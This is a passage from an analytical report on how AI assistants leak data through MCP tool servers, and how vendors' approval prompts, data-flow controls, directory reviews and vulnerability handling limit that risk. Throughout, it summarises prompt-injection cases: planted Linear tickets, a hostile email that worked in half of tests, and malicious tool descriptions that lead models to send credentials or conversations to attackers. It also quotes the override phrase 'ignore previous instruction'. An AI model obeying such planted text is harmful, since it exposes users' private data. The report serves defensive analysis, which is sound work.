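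Most real approvals fall between these cases, and three conditions seem to matter in judging them. The prompt has to show what data will leave and who will receive it. The person has to be able to tell whether that is acceptable, which an accountant can do for an invoice but probably not for a shell command. Refusing also has to be a realistic option, which it hardly is on the fortieth prompt of the day or when it means abandoning the task. If any of these conditions is missing, the click is poor evidence that the person accepted the risk.

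OpenAI advises people to let ChatGPT remember an approval ("Always Allow") only if they trust the application to make further write actions that they won't see, and ChatGPT forgets the choice when the conversation ends. A user who ignores that advice takes on some responsibility for what the named tool does in that conversation. It would be hard to hold the user responsible if the tool's description has since changed, or if a call carries data from a different server. The user approved one tool and could not have known what else would later be in the model's context.

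When an administrator picks looser approval settings, the employee bears less responsibility for a leak and the company bears more. The company chose fewer prompts in exchange for faster work, presumably knowing what was in its systems. But it could make that choice properly only if the vendor had explained the settings, and a whitepaper that says "always" in one place and offers "broader app use" in another makes them unnecessarily hard to understand.

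These distinctions are useful only if someone can later find out what the user saw. The Model Context Protocol recommends that clients log tool use for audits, and OpenAI gives business customers a record of each app request, including the inputs, for 30 days. The documented fields in OpenAI's records cover the request and the response, but not whether a person approved the call or how much of it the prompt displayed. After a leak, a company could establish which data left and still be unable to show whether its employee had agreed to send it.

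## Controls on where data may flow

A data-flow control is a rule, enforced by software, about which data may go to which destination. It doesn't depend on a user noticing something odd in an approval prompt or on the model recognising an attack. If a rule allows email only to company addresses, the software blocks every message to any other address.

### Three conditions for a theft

Stealing data by prompt injection requires all three parts of the "lethal trifecta": untrusted content, private data and a way to send data out. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, advises users to avoid combining all three, since removing any one prevents the theft. Without untrusted content, no hostile instruction reaches the model. Without private data, there is nothing to steal, and without a way to send data out, a hijacked model can't deliver it to the attacker.

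Willison argues that MCP makes the combination easy to assemble because it encourages people to mix tools from different sources, and one tool can meet several conditions at once. An email tool gives access to private messages and lets anyone who knows the user's address put text in front of the model. Some ways for data to leave are easy to overlook, since a tool that loads an image or displays a link for the user to click can send data out in the web address.

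Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent have at most two of three properties within one session: processing untrustworthy input, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating externally. If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check must supervise the agent.

Meta's example is an email assistant that reads a spam message with instructions to collect the user's private mail and forward it. The assistant's developer could let it read mail only from trusted senders, keep it away from real data, or let it write only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. An assistant that reads only trusted senders' messages will miss a new client's enquiry, and one with no access to the inbox can do little of an email assistant's work. Restricting the recipients is probably the least disruptive choice for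 most people.

This account covers theft by prompt injection, but other leaks require fewer conditions. In Li and colleagues' tests, models copied credentials into reports without an attacker, which required only private data and somewhere to write it. A malicious server supplies both the hostile text and a way to send data out, so once it is connected, the main condition left to remove is access to private data.

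### Separate requests

OpenAI's guide for programmers shows how to separate web access from private data. In its example, a company wants to compare a public announcement with its private customer records. If one request can both search the web and read the records, a hostile web page could make the model put a customer's details in a web address. OpenAI therefore recommends two requests. In the first, the model collects the public facts using only web search. The developer's program then passes the relevant facts to a second request, in which the model can search the customer records but can't use the web.

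The order of the two requests matters. A hostile sentence from the web page might remain among the "facts" passed to the second request, which also contains the customer records. But that request would have no web tool to send the records out, so the most likely harm is a wrong answer. If the model read the records first and then searched the web in the same context, it could include the records in its search terms. Meta describes a similar one-way switch within a single session, in which an agent browses the internet first and loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

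The developer has to build this separation because there is no setting for it. It works with any server, but the server that holds the customer records still receives the model's search terms.

Selecting one app at a time in ChatGPT does not give users the same protection. OpenAI explains that the selection applies to a single message, but the results stay available in the chat. A customer record fetched in the first message is therefore still in the context when the user calls a different server in the third. Starting a new conversation separates the apps better, but not completely, because ChatGPT can use its memory of earlier conversations to write a request to an app. Enterprise administrators can control whether memory is available.

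### Limits on tools and their inputs

A parameter constraint limits what the model can put in one field of a tool call. OpenAI offers these optional constraints to administrators of Enterprise workspaces, who can apply them to custom servers as well as ready-made apps. For example, an administrator could make the "to" field of an email tool accept only addresses at the company's domain. A hijacked model could still write the attacker's message, but ChatGPT would not send it. The model also receives the constraints in advance, so it can explain the limit to the user and suggest another way to do the task.

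OpenAI's examples remove different conditions for a leak. Limiting recipients blocks a route by which data could leave, while letting the model search only messages from approved senders keeps out untrusted content. A third example lets a code tool fetch issues only from the organisation's own repositories. This rule would not have blocked the hostile issue in Invariant Labs' GitHub demonstration, because that issue was in the victim's own public repository. A rule that allowed pull requests only in named private repositories would have kept the salary off the public page.

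Constraints work best on fields with a predictable format, such as an address or a repository name. They work less well on search queries and message bodies, which can contain almost anything. An administrator could limit a weather tool to a list of cities, but couldn't list in advance every search a lawyer might need to run for a case.

A tool allowlist is a simpler control that limits which tools the model can call. In OpenAI's API, the model gets all of a server's tools unless the developer selects which ones to import. In ChatGPT, Enterprise and Edu administrators can enable or disable individual actions on a custom server. Pro users can connect custom servers only for reading and fetching.

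Allowing only read actions doesn't prevent leaks, as Embrace The Red's *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data* shows. At the time of the test, a custom server for ChatGPT's deep research could offer only two tools, search and fetch. The security blog's author built such a server that logged everything it received, connected it alongside the project tracker Linear, and planted instructions in Linear tickets and in the server's tool description. ChatGPT combined the details of a company service and its credentials from several tickets and sent them to the custom server as a search query.

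During the test, ChatGPT also happened to read an old Linear ticket containing an injection that the author had written to test a different AI agent, and it started looking for a Slack tool to carry out the instructions. The post gives no success rate for its demonstrations, but they show that all the tools in a research session share one pool of data. The author advises against connecting sensitive sources and dubious servers to the same research task.

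Administrators can also keep some private data out of the conversation. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026), new controls over what ChatGPT can read from Google Drive, Microsoft Teams and Outlook became available on 16 October in Enterprise workspaces where they are enabled. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* explains that administrators can block whole shared drives or particular teams, and exclude emails with chosen sensitivity labels (tags such as "Confidential" that a company attaches to its documents). The email control doesn't check the labels of attached files, and none of these settings covers custom servers.

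OpenAI's whitepaper describes "domain restriction" as a setting that limits external calls to approved domains, which administrators configure under "Manage domains". But according to OpenAI's more recent help page, "Manage domains" controls which email domains members' accounts can have when they connect an app. If the help page is right, the setting keeps personal accounts out of the workspace but doesn't limit where ChatGPT sends data.

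### Blocked links and network limits

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains why a list of trusted websites is not enough to stop leaks through web addresses. Many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a link can begin at a trusted site and end at an attacker's. A strict list would also produce warnings so often that people could learn to click through them.

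ChatGPT instead checks the exact address. OpenAI runs a crawler that records public web addresses and has no access to anyone's conversations. If the crawler has already recorded an address, ChatGPT can open it automatically, because an address that existed independently of the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's data. Otherwise, ChatGPT either looks for another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

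This check requires no action from the user. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) calls the mechanism Safe Url and says it also covers searches in deep research and navigation in Atlas, OpenAI's browser. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* dates the change to around August 2025 and concludes that it has made attacks more complex without solving the problem. Similarly, according to Willison (2026), Claude's fetching tool opens only exact addresses that the user entered or that its search tool returned.

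However, these rules apply only to URLs. OpenAI guarantees that the agent won't quietly leak data through the URL itself, but this guarantee doesn't cover a home address in a text field of an MCP tool call.

Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting, goes much further. It limits browsing to stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network, and it switches off deep research, agent mode and file downloads. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it in February for Enterprise, Edu, healthcare and teachers' accounts, and OpenAI extended it to personal and self-service Business accounts in June. OpenAI says it is meant for a small group, such as executives and security teams, and is "not necessary for most users".

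According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the mode's effect on MCP servers depends on the type of account. On personal and self-service Business accounts, it blocks live access to outside services and write actions that conflict with its protections. In workspaces with managed roles, administrators assign Lockdown Mode to selected staff and separately choose which apps and MCP servers those people can use. A staff member in Lockdown Mode could therefore still have a custom server connected. For these users, OpenAI recommends against enabling any action on an untrusted app, or any write action whose effects an outsider might be able to see.

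Lockdown Mode does not affect Codex. Developers who give Codex internet access can limit it to listed domains and certain types of request. Researchers have found ways around two hard limits, Claude's link rule and Lockdown Mode, according to Willison and to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*.

| Control | Who sets it | On by default? | Does it cover custom servers? |
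|---|---|---|---|
| Separate requests in the API | Developer | No | Yes |
| Parameter constraints | Enterprise administrator | No | Yes |
| Tool allowlist in the API | Developer | No | Yes |
| Action controls in ChatGPT | Enterprise or Edu administrator | New actions start off | Yes |
| Limits on what ChatGPT reads from Drive, Teams and Outlook | Enterprise administrator | No | No |
| Link check in ChatGPT | OpenAI | Yes | Only links, not the inputs to tool calls |
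| Lockdown Mode | User, or administrator in a managed workspace | No | Depends on the account |

### Tracking data through the model

The controls described so far check a tool, a field or an address, and most of them don't check where the contents came from. An email to an approved customer can pass a recipient rule even if its text includes another customer's records. Information-flow tracking addresses this by labeling data and keeping the labels attached as the agent works. The idea goes back to Denning's 1976 model of secure information flow for ordinary computer systems.

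Two designs from 2025 apply it to AI agents: CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, and FIDES, by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft. According to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, CaMeL separates the choice of steps from the data those steps handle, while FIDES attaches confidentiality and integrity labels and enforces them as the agent runs. These labels record who may see the data and whether it comes from a trusted source.

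Suppose an employee asks an assistant to email a renewal quote to a customer, Dana, using her customer record and the current price on a supplier's web page. The labels might look like this:

| Data | Trusted? | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's request | Yes | The company |
| Dana's customer record | Yes | The company and Dana |
| The supplier's web page | No | Anyone |
| A quote that combines the record and the page | No | The company and Dana |

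The last row follows from two rules about combining data. The result is untrusted if any input is untrusted, and only people who may read every input may read the result. For the quote, those are the people in both {the company, Dana} and {anyone}, so only the company and Dana may read it.

Before the email goes out, the software checks it against a policy. A sensible policy would require the recipient's address to come from a trusted source and the recipient to be allowed to read everything in the message. The quote passes because the address comes from Dana's record and Dana is allowed to read the text. Part of the text is untrusted, so the quote could still include a false price planted on a page.

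If the web page contains a hidden instruction to send the record to another address, the software blocks the email because that address came from an untrusted page. If the instruction is to add a second customer's record to Dana's email, the software checks who may read the combined text. The company and Dana may read the original text, and the company and the second customer may read the added record. Only the company may read both, so the software blocks the email to Dana. The same check would stop the model from putting Dana's discount in a web address, because the site's owner is not allowed to read it.

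#### CaMeL

CaMeL divides the work between two models. The first receives only the employee's request and writes a complete short program that looks up Dana's record, fetches the web page, extracts the price, and sends the quote to the address in the record. It writes the program before either model reads the page, so text on the page can't add a step or replace the recipient.

The second model reads the page and extracts the price. It has no tools, so the hidden instruction can at most make it return a wrong value. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks the labels and checks each call against the policy.

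The drawback is that some tasks can't be planned in advance. If an employee asks an assistant to "do whatever Sam's email asks", the steps depend on text the first model hasn't received.

#### FIDES

FIDES lets the model choose each step after seeing the results of the last one, which is closer to how agents normally work. The software keeps one label for the model's whole context. When the model reads the supplier's page, the context becomes untrusted, and so does everything the model writes afterwards. Under a strict policy, the model can no longer send the email, even to Dana.

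To avoid this, FIDES can store the page outside the model's context and give the model only a placeholder. A separate model without tools can read the stored page and return an answer in a fixed format, such as a number. The main model can then plan the email without reading the hidden instruction. This leaves the agent more flexible than a program written in advance would. But if a task requires the main model to read a stranger's message in full, its context still becomes untrusted.

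#### Labels for MCP servers

Both designs need someone to choose the labels. The vendor can build the tracking, but only the company knows whether Dana may see a particular discount. Labels from a custom server would be no more reliable than its read-only labels, so the safe default for a client would be to treat everything from such a server as untrusted and everything the user already has as private. That would block some useful calls, but the client could then ask the user about a specific problem, such as a second customer's record in Dana's email. Users can answer that question more easily than a request to approve "send_email".

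Labels also miss some influences. An agent could reveal whether a customer is in debt by choosing between two harmless messages, without copying any of the record into either. The survey concludes that unsafe behaviour can come from "influence, not content alone", and describes newer systems that try to track influence. One of them, Agent-Sentry, checks whether untrusted sources have affected the inputs to sensitive tools.

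Research continued through late 2026. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) applies information-flow control to privacy leaks from agents, and *PACE* (2026) ties what an agent may do to where its data came from. *Flowsh* (2026) applies information-flow control to the command line, through which data left in the Sentry case. The controls OpenAI describes for ChatGPT are narrower. Its sensitivity-label settings can keep a confidential email out of the conversation, but they don't track the contents of an email that gets in. Safe Url comes closer to tracking because it tries to detect when a link is about to send out information from the conversation.

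### Training the model to refuse

Vendors also train models to ignore hostile instructions, which requires almost nothing of the user. OpenAI says that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. But tests by Zhao and colleagues showed that resistance varies widely between models.

A more convincing attack can still work on a model that resists simple ones. OpenAI gives a 2025 example, reported by outside researchers, of an email that read like a colleague's routine follow-up about a restructuring. The email told the recipient's assistant that it had full authority to look up an employee's details and submit them to an outside address. The attack worked in 50% of tests when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about new employees. That figure covers one attack and one request, so it is not a general failure rate, and the models have since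 changed.

Some companies sell filters that try to recognise hostile text before the model reads it. OpenAI says these usually miss well-developed attacks, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. Willison is also suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, which would be a failing grade in web security. If an attacker emailed 1,000 assistants, a filter with that catch rate would let about 50 messages through.

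OpenAI rightly argues that designers should limit the damage a successful manipulation can do. It compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie and succeed, so its systems cap the refunds. Training makes an attack less likely to succeed, and a data-flow control limits what the attacker gets if it does. The two work well together, but a vendor can't justify leaving out the limits by citing a good resistance score.

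### What strict controls cost

Vendors reply that strict controls make their products less useful, and they are clearly right about the broadest controls. Few people would pay for ChatGPT if Lockdown Mode were permanently on, since they would lose live browsing, deep research and agent mode. Meta, which recommends the Rule of Two, also concedes that the rule will not suit some popular uses, such as agents that run in the background, where human approval is disruptive or ineffective.

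The reply is much weaker for narrow controls. The link check is on for everyone, and it avoids most of the friction of a trusted-site list because it tests something more specific than whether a site is trusted. A rule that staff can share files only within the company would rarely bother a team that never shares files outside it. The same rule would be a nuisance for a sales team, so OpenAI can't sensibly impose it on every customer.

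Usefulness also doesn't explain why OpenAI offers parameter constraints only to Enterprise customers. A ten-person accountancy firm on the Business plan, where apps are on by default, has the same reason to restrict who receives its clients' tax records. OpenAI may think small firms have nobody to write such rules. That is plausible for a pattern that matches repository names, but less so for "email only people at our company".

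The controls on links and tool inputs show that a vendor can protect people who mix tools, at least in part, which supports giving it the duty to provide rules on where data may flow. These controls came after Willison wrote in 2025 that once users start mixing tools themselves, "there's nothing those vendors can do to protect you". He also noted that the research designs available at the time could help application developers but not end users. For someone using ChatGPT or Claude, the vendor is the application developer, and only OpenAI can add information-flow tracking to ChatGPT.

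### After the data reaches the server

A flow rule can allow a transfer of data that later leaks. If an employee books a flight and the airline's server needs their date of birth, sending it is legitimate, and even a perfect tracking system would allow it. But the tracking system's label on the data stays in the client, and nothing requires the server's software to enforce it.

OpenAI's network limits do not extend to the custom server either. A custom server can display its own interface inside ChatGPT, in a sandbox that restricts which addresses the interface can contact. But a page from the server's own site that is embedded in that interface follows its own rules for network requests. OpenAI's *Security & Privacy* says that the code on the server itself "has no network restrictions beyond what your hosting environment enforces".

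Honest developers also make mistakes that a client can't see. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) presents MCP-BiFlow, a tool that analyses the code of MCP servers and follows data both from incoming requests into the server's code and from the server back towards the model. The study concludes that unsafe flows are "a recurring structural weakness" in MCP servers. Only the server's developer can fix them, though the client can limit the damage by sending less data.

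## What reviewing and listing a server establishes

Vendors say they haven't checked custom servers, but they do check the ones in their directories, where a user can pick a connector by name and may see a checkmark beside it. How far users can rely on that checkmark depends on what the vendor tested and whether the test could have caught leaks like the ones described so far.

### From submission to listing at Anthropic

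Suppose a small company writes a remote server that lets Claude look up and send invoices, and submits it to Claude's directory. Anthropic automatically scans the server for compliance with its policy and by default lists it as a Community connector. Before connecting, users see a reminder that Anthropic hasn't reviewed the server in depth.

Under Anthropic's criteria, a tool can't mix reading and writing, its labels must be accurate, and its description must match what it does. Anthropic rejects descriptions that contain hidden instructions or direct Claude to call tools the user didn't request. The fake spelling checker built by Trail of Bits, whose description had the model copy out the whole conversation, would break several of these rules. A scan has a fair chance of catching it, because the hostile text has to be in the description to work. Anthropic's directory policy also forbids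 servers from collecting more conversation data than they need, "even for logging purposes". Compliance with that rule is much harder to check, because the logs are on the developer's machines.

If Anthropic's systems flag a connector as highly useful to Claude's users, Anthropic may escalate its listing to Verified review, in which reviewers run a functional test of each tool. Developers can't apply for this review. Usefulness is an odd criterion from a privacy standpoint, because a popular recipe app could get the closer review while a little-used payroll connector stays at Community.

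A Verified connector gets the checkmark and can show embedded websites inside the conversation. Anthropic says a Community connector's tools otherwise have the same capabilities and access as any other connector's. Custom connectors get no review.

Anthropic also says that verification "isn't a security audit", because the developer runs the server and can change its tools after the review. Another reason is that a functional test can establish that the "send invoice" tool sends an invoice, but it reveals little about who else can read the company's database.

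Anthropic is less clear in its directory policy and terms. In the policy, it says it reviews submissions for "safety, security, and compatibility", initially and on an ongoing basis. In the terms, it says it may test software for security vulnerabilities but has no obligation to monitor it. These statements can be true together, but a customer who read only the policy would reasonably expect more than the terms promise.

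### OpenAI's directory and the MCP Registry

OpenAI opened its directory to outside developers on 17 December 2025 (OpenAI, *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*, 2025). The directory now lists "plugins", packages that can include an MCP server. According to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, the invoice company would first verify its identity, then prove control of its domain by publishing a code that OpenAI supplies. It would also provide a test account, five requests the plugin should handle and three it should decline. OpenAI's reviewers use these to test the plugin, and the company can publish it once they approve.

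Two rules in OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* are directly relevant to leaks. Tools must request only the minimum information for their task, and OpenAI won't approve plugins that mainly serve as unofficial connectors to someone else's service. The flight-booking server that requests the user's income would probably break the first rule. Reviewers can catch that kind of request because the tool's definition lists its input fields.

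Anthropic's policy requires developers to own or control the addresses their software connects to, but Anthropic doesn't ask for technical proof of domain ownership.

The official MCP Registry has a narrower purpose, which is to give developers a central place to publish "self-reported information" about their servers (Model Context Protocol, 2025). It launched as a preview on 8 September 2025 and is still in preview. It holds names, addresses and installation details for marketplaces to build on, and its maintainers don't intend AI applications to use it directly. Publishers must prove that they control the GitHub account or domain in the server's name. The maintainers leave security scanning to those marketplaces and to package libraries such as npm, which store much of the code.

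The MCP Registry's moderation policy advises users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove malware and spam when they find it, but they don't remove servers for having security vulnerabilities. The registry's ownership check has also had a flaw, described in OSV's *CVE-2026-45781*, an entry in a public vulnerability database. Versions before 1.7.9 skipped the check for one type of package if the outside library was too busy to respond, so a publisher could attach their own server name to software they didn't control.

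| Listing | Proof of who runs the server | Testing before listing | After the tools change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, Community | Developer's own assurance | Automatic policy scan | Anthropic may review again |
| Claude, Verified | Developer's own assurance | The same scan; a functional test of each tool earns the label | Anthropic may review again |
| OpenAI's directory | Identity check and domain code | Automated checks and test cases | Daily scan of tool definitions |
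| MCP Registry | Control of a GitHub account or domain | No security testing | Left to package libraries and marketplaces |

### What can change after approval

OpenAI does the most to monitor a server after listing it. Its daily scan compares the server's tools with the approved definitions. If the invoice company rewrites a tool's description, ChatGPT keeps the old description until the new one passes automated checks. New tools also stay unavailable until they pass. The fact-of-the-day server's hostile new description would have had to pass those checks.

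But the scan covers only the definitions. According to OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*, OpenAI keeps no copy of the server's code, and tool calls go to the live server. If the invoice company began selling its customers' invoices to a data broker, the scan would not detect it.

The review also doesn't cover tool results. OpenAI tells developers that they don't need a new scan or submission when live results change. Requiring one would be impractical, since an invoice server returns different invoices every day. A listed server can therefore pass on hostile content that reviewers couldn't have checked because it was written after the review. An invoice's notes field contains whatever the supplier typed there, just as GitHub's server returned a stranger's issue and Sentry's returned a fake error report.

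The label on a Claude user's connection can also change without the user doing anything. When a provider moves its server to a new address, existing connections keep using the old one, but Claude starts showing them as Custom. Anthropic describes this as routine. "Custom" therefore doesn't always mean that the user added the server by hand.

The client can also undermine a review. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, connected Cursor to two servers that each had a tool named "send_email". Cursor always ran the tool from the server listed first in its settings, even when the model had chosen the other one. If only one server had been verified, a user could have approved a call to that server and had the email sent through the unverified one. Cursor classified the behaviour as a functional issue.

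### The postmark-mcp case

Postmark is a service that companies use to send email from their software. It had its own MCP server on GitHub but had not published it on npm, the main library of JavaScript packages. In September 2025, someone else published one there under the same name, postmark-mcp. According to Koi, the security company that found the package, its developer had copied Postmark's code. The first 15 versions worked normally. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every outgoing email to an address the developer controlled.

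The Hacker News (2025) dates the upload to 15 September, and ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates the malicious version to 17 September. Koi published its findings on 25 September, according to Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025). The next day, a public database of malicious packages listed the package (OSV's *MAL-2025-47604*, 2025). The developer did not answer Koi's questions but deleted the package from npm. Postmark said that it had nothing to do with the package and that its own service was unaffected.

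If the release dates are right, all 15 clean versions of the package came out within about two days, so most of the trust in it probably came from Postmark's name. Koi instead describes a tool that earned people's trust before it turned malicious, and warns that a tool can be legitimate for months before this happens.

The number of victims is uncertain. Koi estimated 300 organisations, which it calls a guess. It assumed that 20% of the 1,500 weekly downloads it reported were in active use, and that each of those was a separate organisation. At 10 to 50 emails a day each, the developer would have received 3,000 to 15,000 emails daily. The Hacker News gives 1,643 downloads in total, about what Koi's weekly figure would produce over the package's short life. But one company can download a package many times, and automated systems download packages too.

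Three kinds of review would have missed the line of code in version 1.0.16 that added an extra recipient to emails. A functional test would have passed, because the email arrived. A scan of tool definitions would have found no change, because the new line was in the code. An approval prompt wouldn't have shown the extra recipient, because the server added it after the client had sent the call.

Checking who was behind the package would have worked much better. OpenAI's rule against unofficial connectors should have excluded it, and so should Anthropic's requirement that a server call the developer's own service or one the developer legitimately represents. In the MCP Registry, the developer could not have listed it under a name tied to Postmark's domain. But proof of identity would not have helped if a Postmark employee had added the line.

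### How carefully marketplaces screen servers

Many servers reach users through independent marketplaces. Li and Gao collected 67,057 listings from six of them, counting npm as one, in June and July 2025. Their study predates the MCP Registry and doesn't cover Anthropic's or OpenAI's directory.

Li and Gao's most worrying finding is that outsiders could take over some listings. Nearly all the servers on four of the marketplaces were hosted on GitHub, and the marketplaces stored only links to them. When someone deletes a GitHub account, its name becomes available again after 90 days. An attacker can then register the name, recreate the server and inherit the old listing. Li and Gao found 212 listings exposed in this way and another 304 where the developer had renamed the account and left the old name free. Together, these made up about 1% of the listings on the four marketplaces. They also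 found nine GitHub access tokens that developers had accidentally published on the marketplace mcp.so. Five still worked and could have let an attacker rewrite the owner's server.

Li and Gao's scanner flagged 833 servers as having exploitable flaws in their code. They checked 41 of these by hand and found four false alarms. The scanner found only 18 servers with suspicious tool descriptions, most of them deliberate demonstrations. That low count is only mildly reassuring, because the scanner looked for phrases such as "ignore previous instruction", which a careful attacker would avoid. In a later scan of 33,563 server builds, the security company Island reported at least one finding in 49%, though it says its findings are not confirmed vulnerabilities.

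Similar package names are another weak point. On npm, Li and Gao found 408 groups of MCP packages whose names differed only in an addition such as "-mcp" or "-mcp-server". In 80.6% of the groups, the packages came from different developers. Most may be harmless, but a user choosing between them has little information to tell them apart.

OX Security, which sells software supply-chain protection, reports that it submitted a harmless stand-in for a malicious server to 11 marketplaces and that nine accepted it. The test appears in *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, which is mainly about a flaw in how MCP software starts local servers. OX Security says in a separate summary that only GitHub's managed registry blocked the submission, which leaves the outcome at one marketplace unexplained. A listing on most of these marketplaces was therefore no evidence that anyone had screened the server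 for malicious behaviour. The test doesn't show how many people would have come across the server, because it measured acceptance, not installation.

### Listed servers that pass data on

A server can pass every check and still send data to companies the user has never heard of. When Claude's directory had 487 connectors, PromptArmor assessed all 7,517 of their tools for signs that they call a second AI service. *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI* reports that 386 tools probably do. Those are only about 5% of the tools, but they belong to 189 connectors, or 39% of the directory.

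One of them is Zoom's tool for searching meetings. PromptArmor warns that if Claude includes something confidential in a search, Zoom may send it to any of 12 other companies that process data for its AI features. Each might store the data in a different country or keep it for a different length of time. An employer that had approved Claude and Zoom might not have considered any of these companies.

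The count is an estimate, because PromptArmor judged how likely each tool was to call another AI service. PromptArmor sells monitoring for this risk. A customer's existing contract with Zoom may well allow this kind of sharing, so it isn't necessarily a leak.

The directories deal with onward sharing mainly by requiring developers to disclose it. Anthropic's terms require developers who collect personal data to publish a privacy policy describing how they and third parties use and share it. OpenAI's guidelines require a policy that lists the categories of recipients. A category such as "AI service providers" could cover all 12 of Zoom's suppliers without naming any of them. The vendor can't see these transfers, so the server developer should be the one to explain them. But a directory could easily require developers to state on the listing whether a tool passes data to another AI service.

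### Does recommending a server add responsibility?

The MCP Registry's maintainers promise little beyond proof of a server's name, so they could reasonably say that a listing is not an endorsement. AI vendors promote their listings more actively. Anthropic called its directory one of "recommended tools" in the launch announcement, *Discover tools that work with Claude*. Every listed connector, including Community ones, is automatically eligible for Claude to suggest during a conversation when it fits the user's task.

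In its FAQ for partners, however, Anthropic says there is "no recommending one connector over another". It probably means that it doesn't favour any connector unfairly. It ranks the directory by usage, and says in *How Claude suggests connected apps* that it takes no payment for recommending apps. That addresses competitors' concerns about fairness, but it doesn't tell users whether a suggested connector is safe. Usage is poor evidence of safety, as the more than 1,600 downloads of postmark-mcp show.

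OpenAI is more selective about which plugins it promotes. Users can find approved plugins by name or direct link, but OpenAI features only a few on the directory's main pages. It chooses these based on usefulness and user satisfaction, and may also proactively suggest them to users.

Suggesting a server adds to the vendor's responsibility, because it weakens the argument that the customer chose the server. That argument clearly holds when a customer pastes in a stranger's address. But a customer who asks Claude for help with invoices and accepts the connector it suggests has relied partly on Anthropic, and is unlikely to know that the connector may have been checked only by an automatic scan.

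How much responsibility a vendor takes on by reviewing and listing a server should depend on what the vendor says and does. A vendor that displays a checkmark should have run the tests it describes. A vendor that suggests connectors should first review those that handle sensitive data. But it would be unfair to blame Anthropic if a Verified developer secretly began selling invoices, since Anthropic had no way to see it and had warned users that the checkmark was not an audit.

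Vendors could object that this punishes them for checking at all. Microsoft says it doesn't test or verify remote servers, and if every review brought more liability, that approach would be the safest for a vendor and the worst for its customers. This is a good reason not to treat a review as a guarantee, but a less persuasive reason not to hold a vendor to its own description of the review.

Refusing to review servers reduces a vendor's responsibility only for problems a review could have found, such as a copied name or a tool that requests too much. It makes no difference in cases like GitHub's, where the server would have passed review. In those leaks, the client controls what data goes where, and its role is the same whether the server is Verified, Community or Custom.

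### Blocking a server and warning its users

Vendors keep broad powers over the servers they list. Anthropic can remove a listing at any time and for any reason, and developers must cover Anthropic's losses if someone brings a claim over their software. OpenAI can remove a plugin without notice. It can also disable apps it suspects are malicious and notify enterprise administrators.

Removing a server's listing doesn't stop the server. When the MCP Registry's maintainers remove a server, they mark it as deleted, but its details stay available and each marketplace decides whether to drop it. Koi pointed out that deleting postmark-mcp from npm left it running on every computer where someone had installed it. The vendor can do more about a remote server, because calls to the server go through the vendor's own systems and the vendor can refuse to send them.

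This power matters most once the vendor knows about a problem. Before 25 September 2025, an AI company could fairly have said it had no reason to suspect postmark-mcp. From 26 September, the package was in a public database that any client could have checked before starting a local server. A vendor that keeps passing data to a server it knows to be malicious can't excuse itself by saying it never reviewed the server. OpenAI seems to accept this in part, since it blocks known malicious domains even for custom servers. But its promise to notify people mentions only enterprise administrators, and a freelancer with a personal account would need the warning just as much and has no administrator to pass it on.

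## When a reported flaw counts as the vendor's own

When a researcher reports a weakness in legitimate software, someone first has to accept responsibility for fixing it. That is a harder decision than blocking a server the vendor knows is malicious. Four reports to Anthropic in 2025 and 2026 show how it has decided which weaknesses are its responsibility, and the MCP project has written rules on the same question.

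### What the MCP project accepts as a vulnerability

The Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* covers flaws in the specification and in the official software development kits (SDKs). Leaked sign-in tokens and one customer gaining access to another's data both count, but only if the specification or an SDK is at fault. The Asana fault would be in scope only if it came from an SDK rather than Asana's own code. When someone reports a flaw in one SDK, its maintainers check whether the others share it so they can release the fixes together.

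The project also keeps a list of intentional behaviours that it doesn't treat as vulnerabilities. One of the most common involves stdio (standard input and output), the channel through which a client talks to a local server. The two programs often have the same permissions, and the SDK doesn't protect either from the other because "a malicious server already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run". A report that one can crash the other is therefore out of scope unless an attacker can reach the same code through a remote connection or use it to escape from a sandbox.

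This reasoning holds when the server's developer is the attacker, because anyone who runs a malicious program is already compromised. It barely applies when text from an outsider causes an honest developer's server to harm its user.

Model Context Protocol's separate *Security Policy* for its reference servers describes them as educational examples, not production-ready software, and states that the repository is not "eligible for security vulnerability reporting".

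### A bug in Anthropic's own extensions

Claude Desktop users can install some local servers as one-click extensions. Anthropic wrote, published and promoted three of them, for Chrome, iMessage and Apple Notes. Koi Security's *PromptJacking* reports that all three had the same serious flaw and a combined total of more than 350,000 downloads.

Each extension built a short script for the Mac and inserted text that Claude supplied, such as a web address, without making sure the Mac would treat it only as text. A hostile web page could therefore give Claude an address containing commands, which the extension would run with the user's full permissions. The attacker could then have taken passwords, cloud keys or private files. Programmers have known how to prevent this type of flaw for decades.

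Koi Security reported the problem on 3 July 2025. Anthropic confirmed a severity of 8.9 out of 10 on CVSS, the usual scale for vulnerabilities, and released a full fix on 28 August. The researchers verified the fix in September and published their report on 5 November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Claude Desktop Extensions Vulnerable to Web-Based Prompt Injection*.

Anthropic treated the flaw as its own, although it could have argued that users had chosen to install the extensions, that the extensions ran with the users' own permissions, and that the attack depended on prompt injection, which no vendor can fully prevent. After the fix, an attacker might still get Claude to open the address, but the extension would no longer run the commands hidden in it. The fix therefore didn't require Claude to get better at recognising hostile pages.

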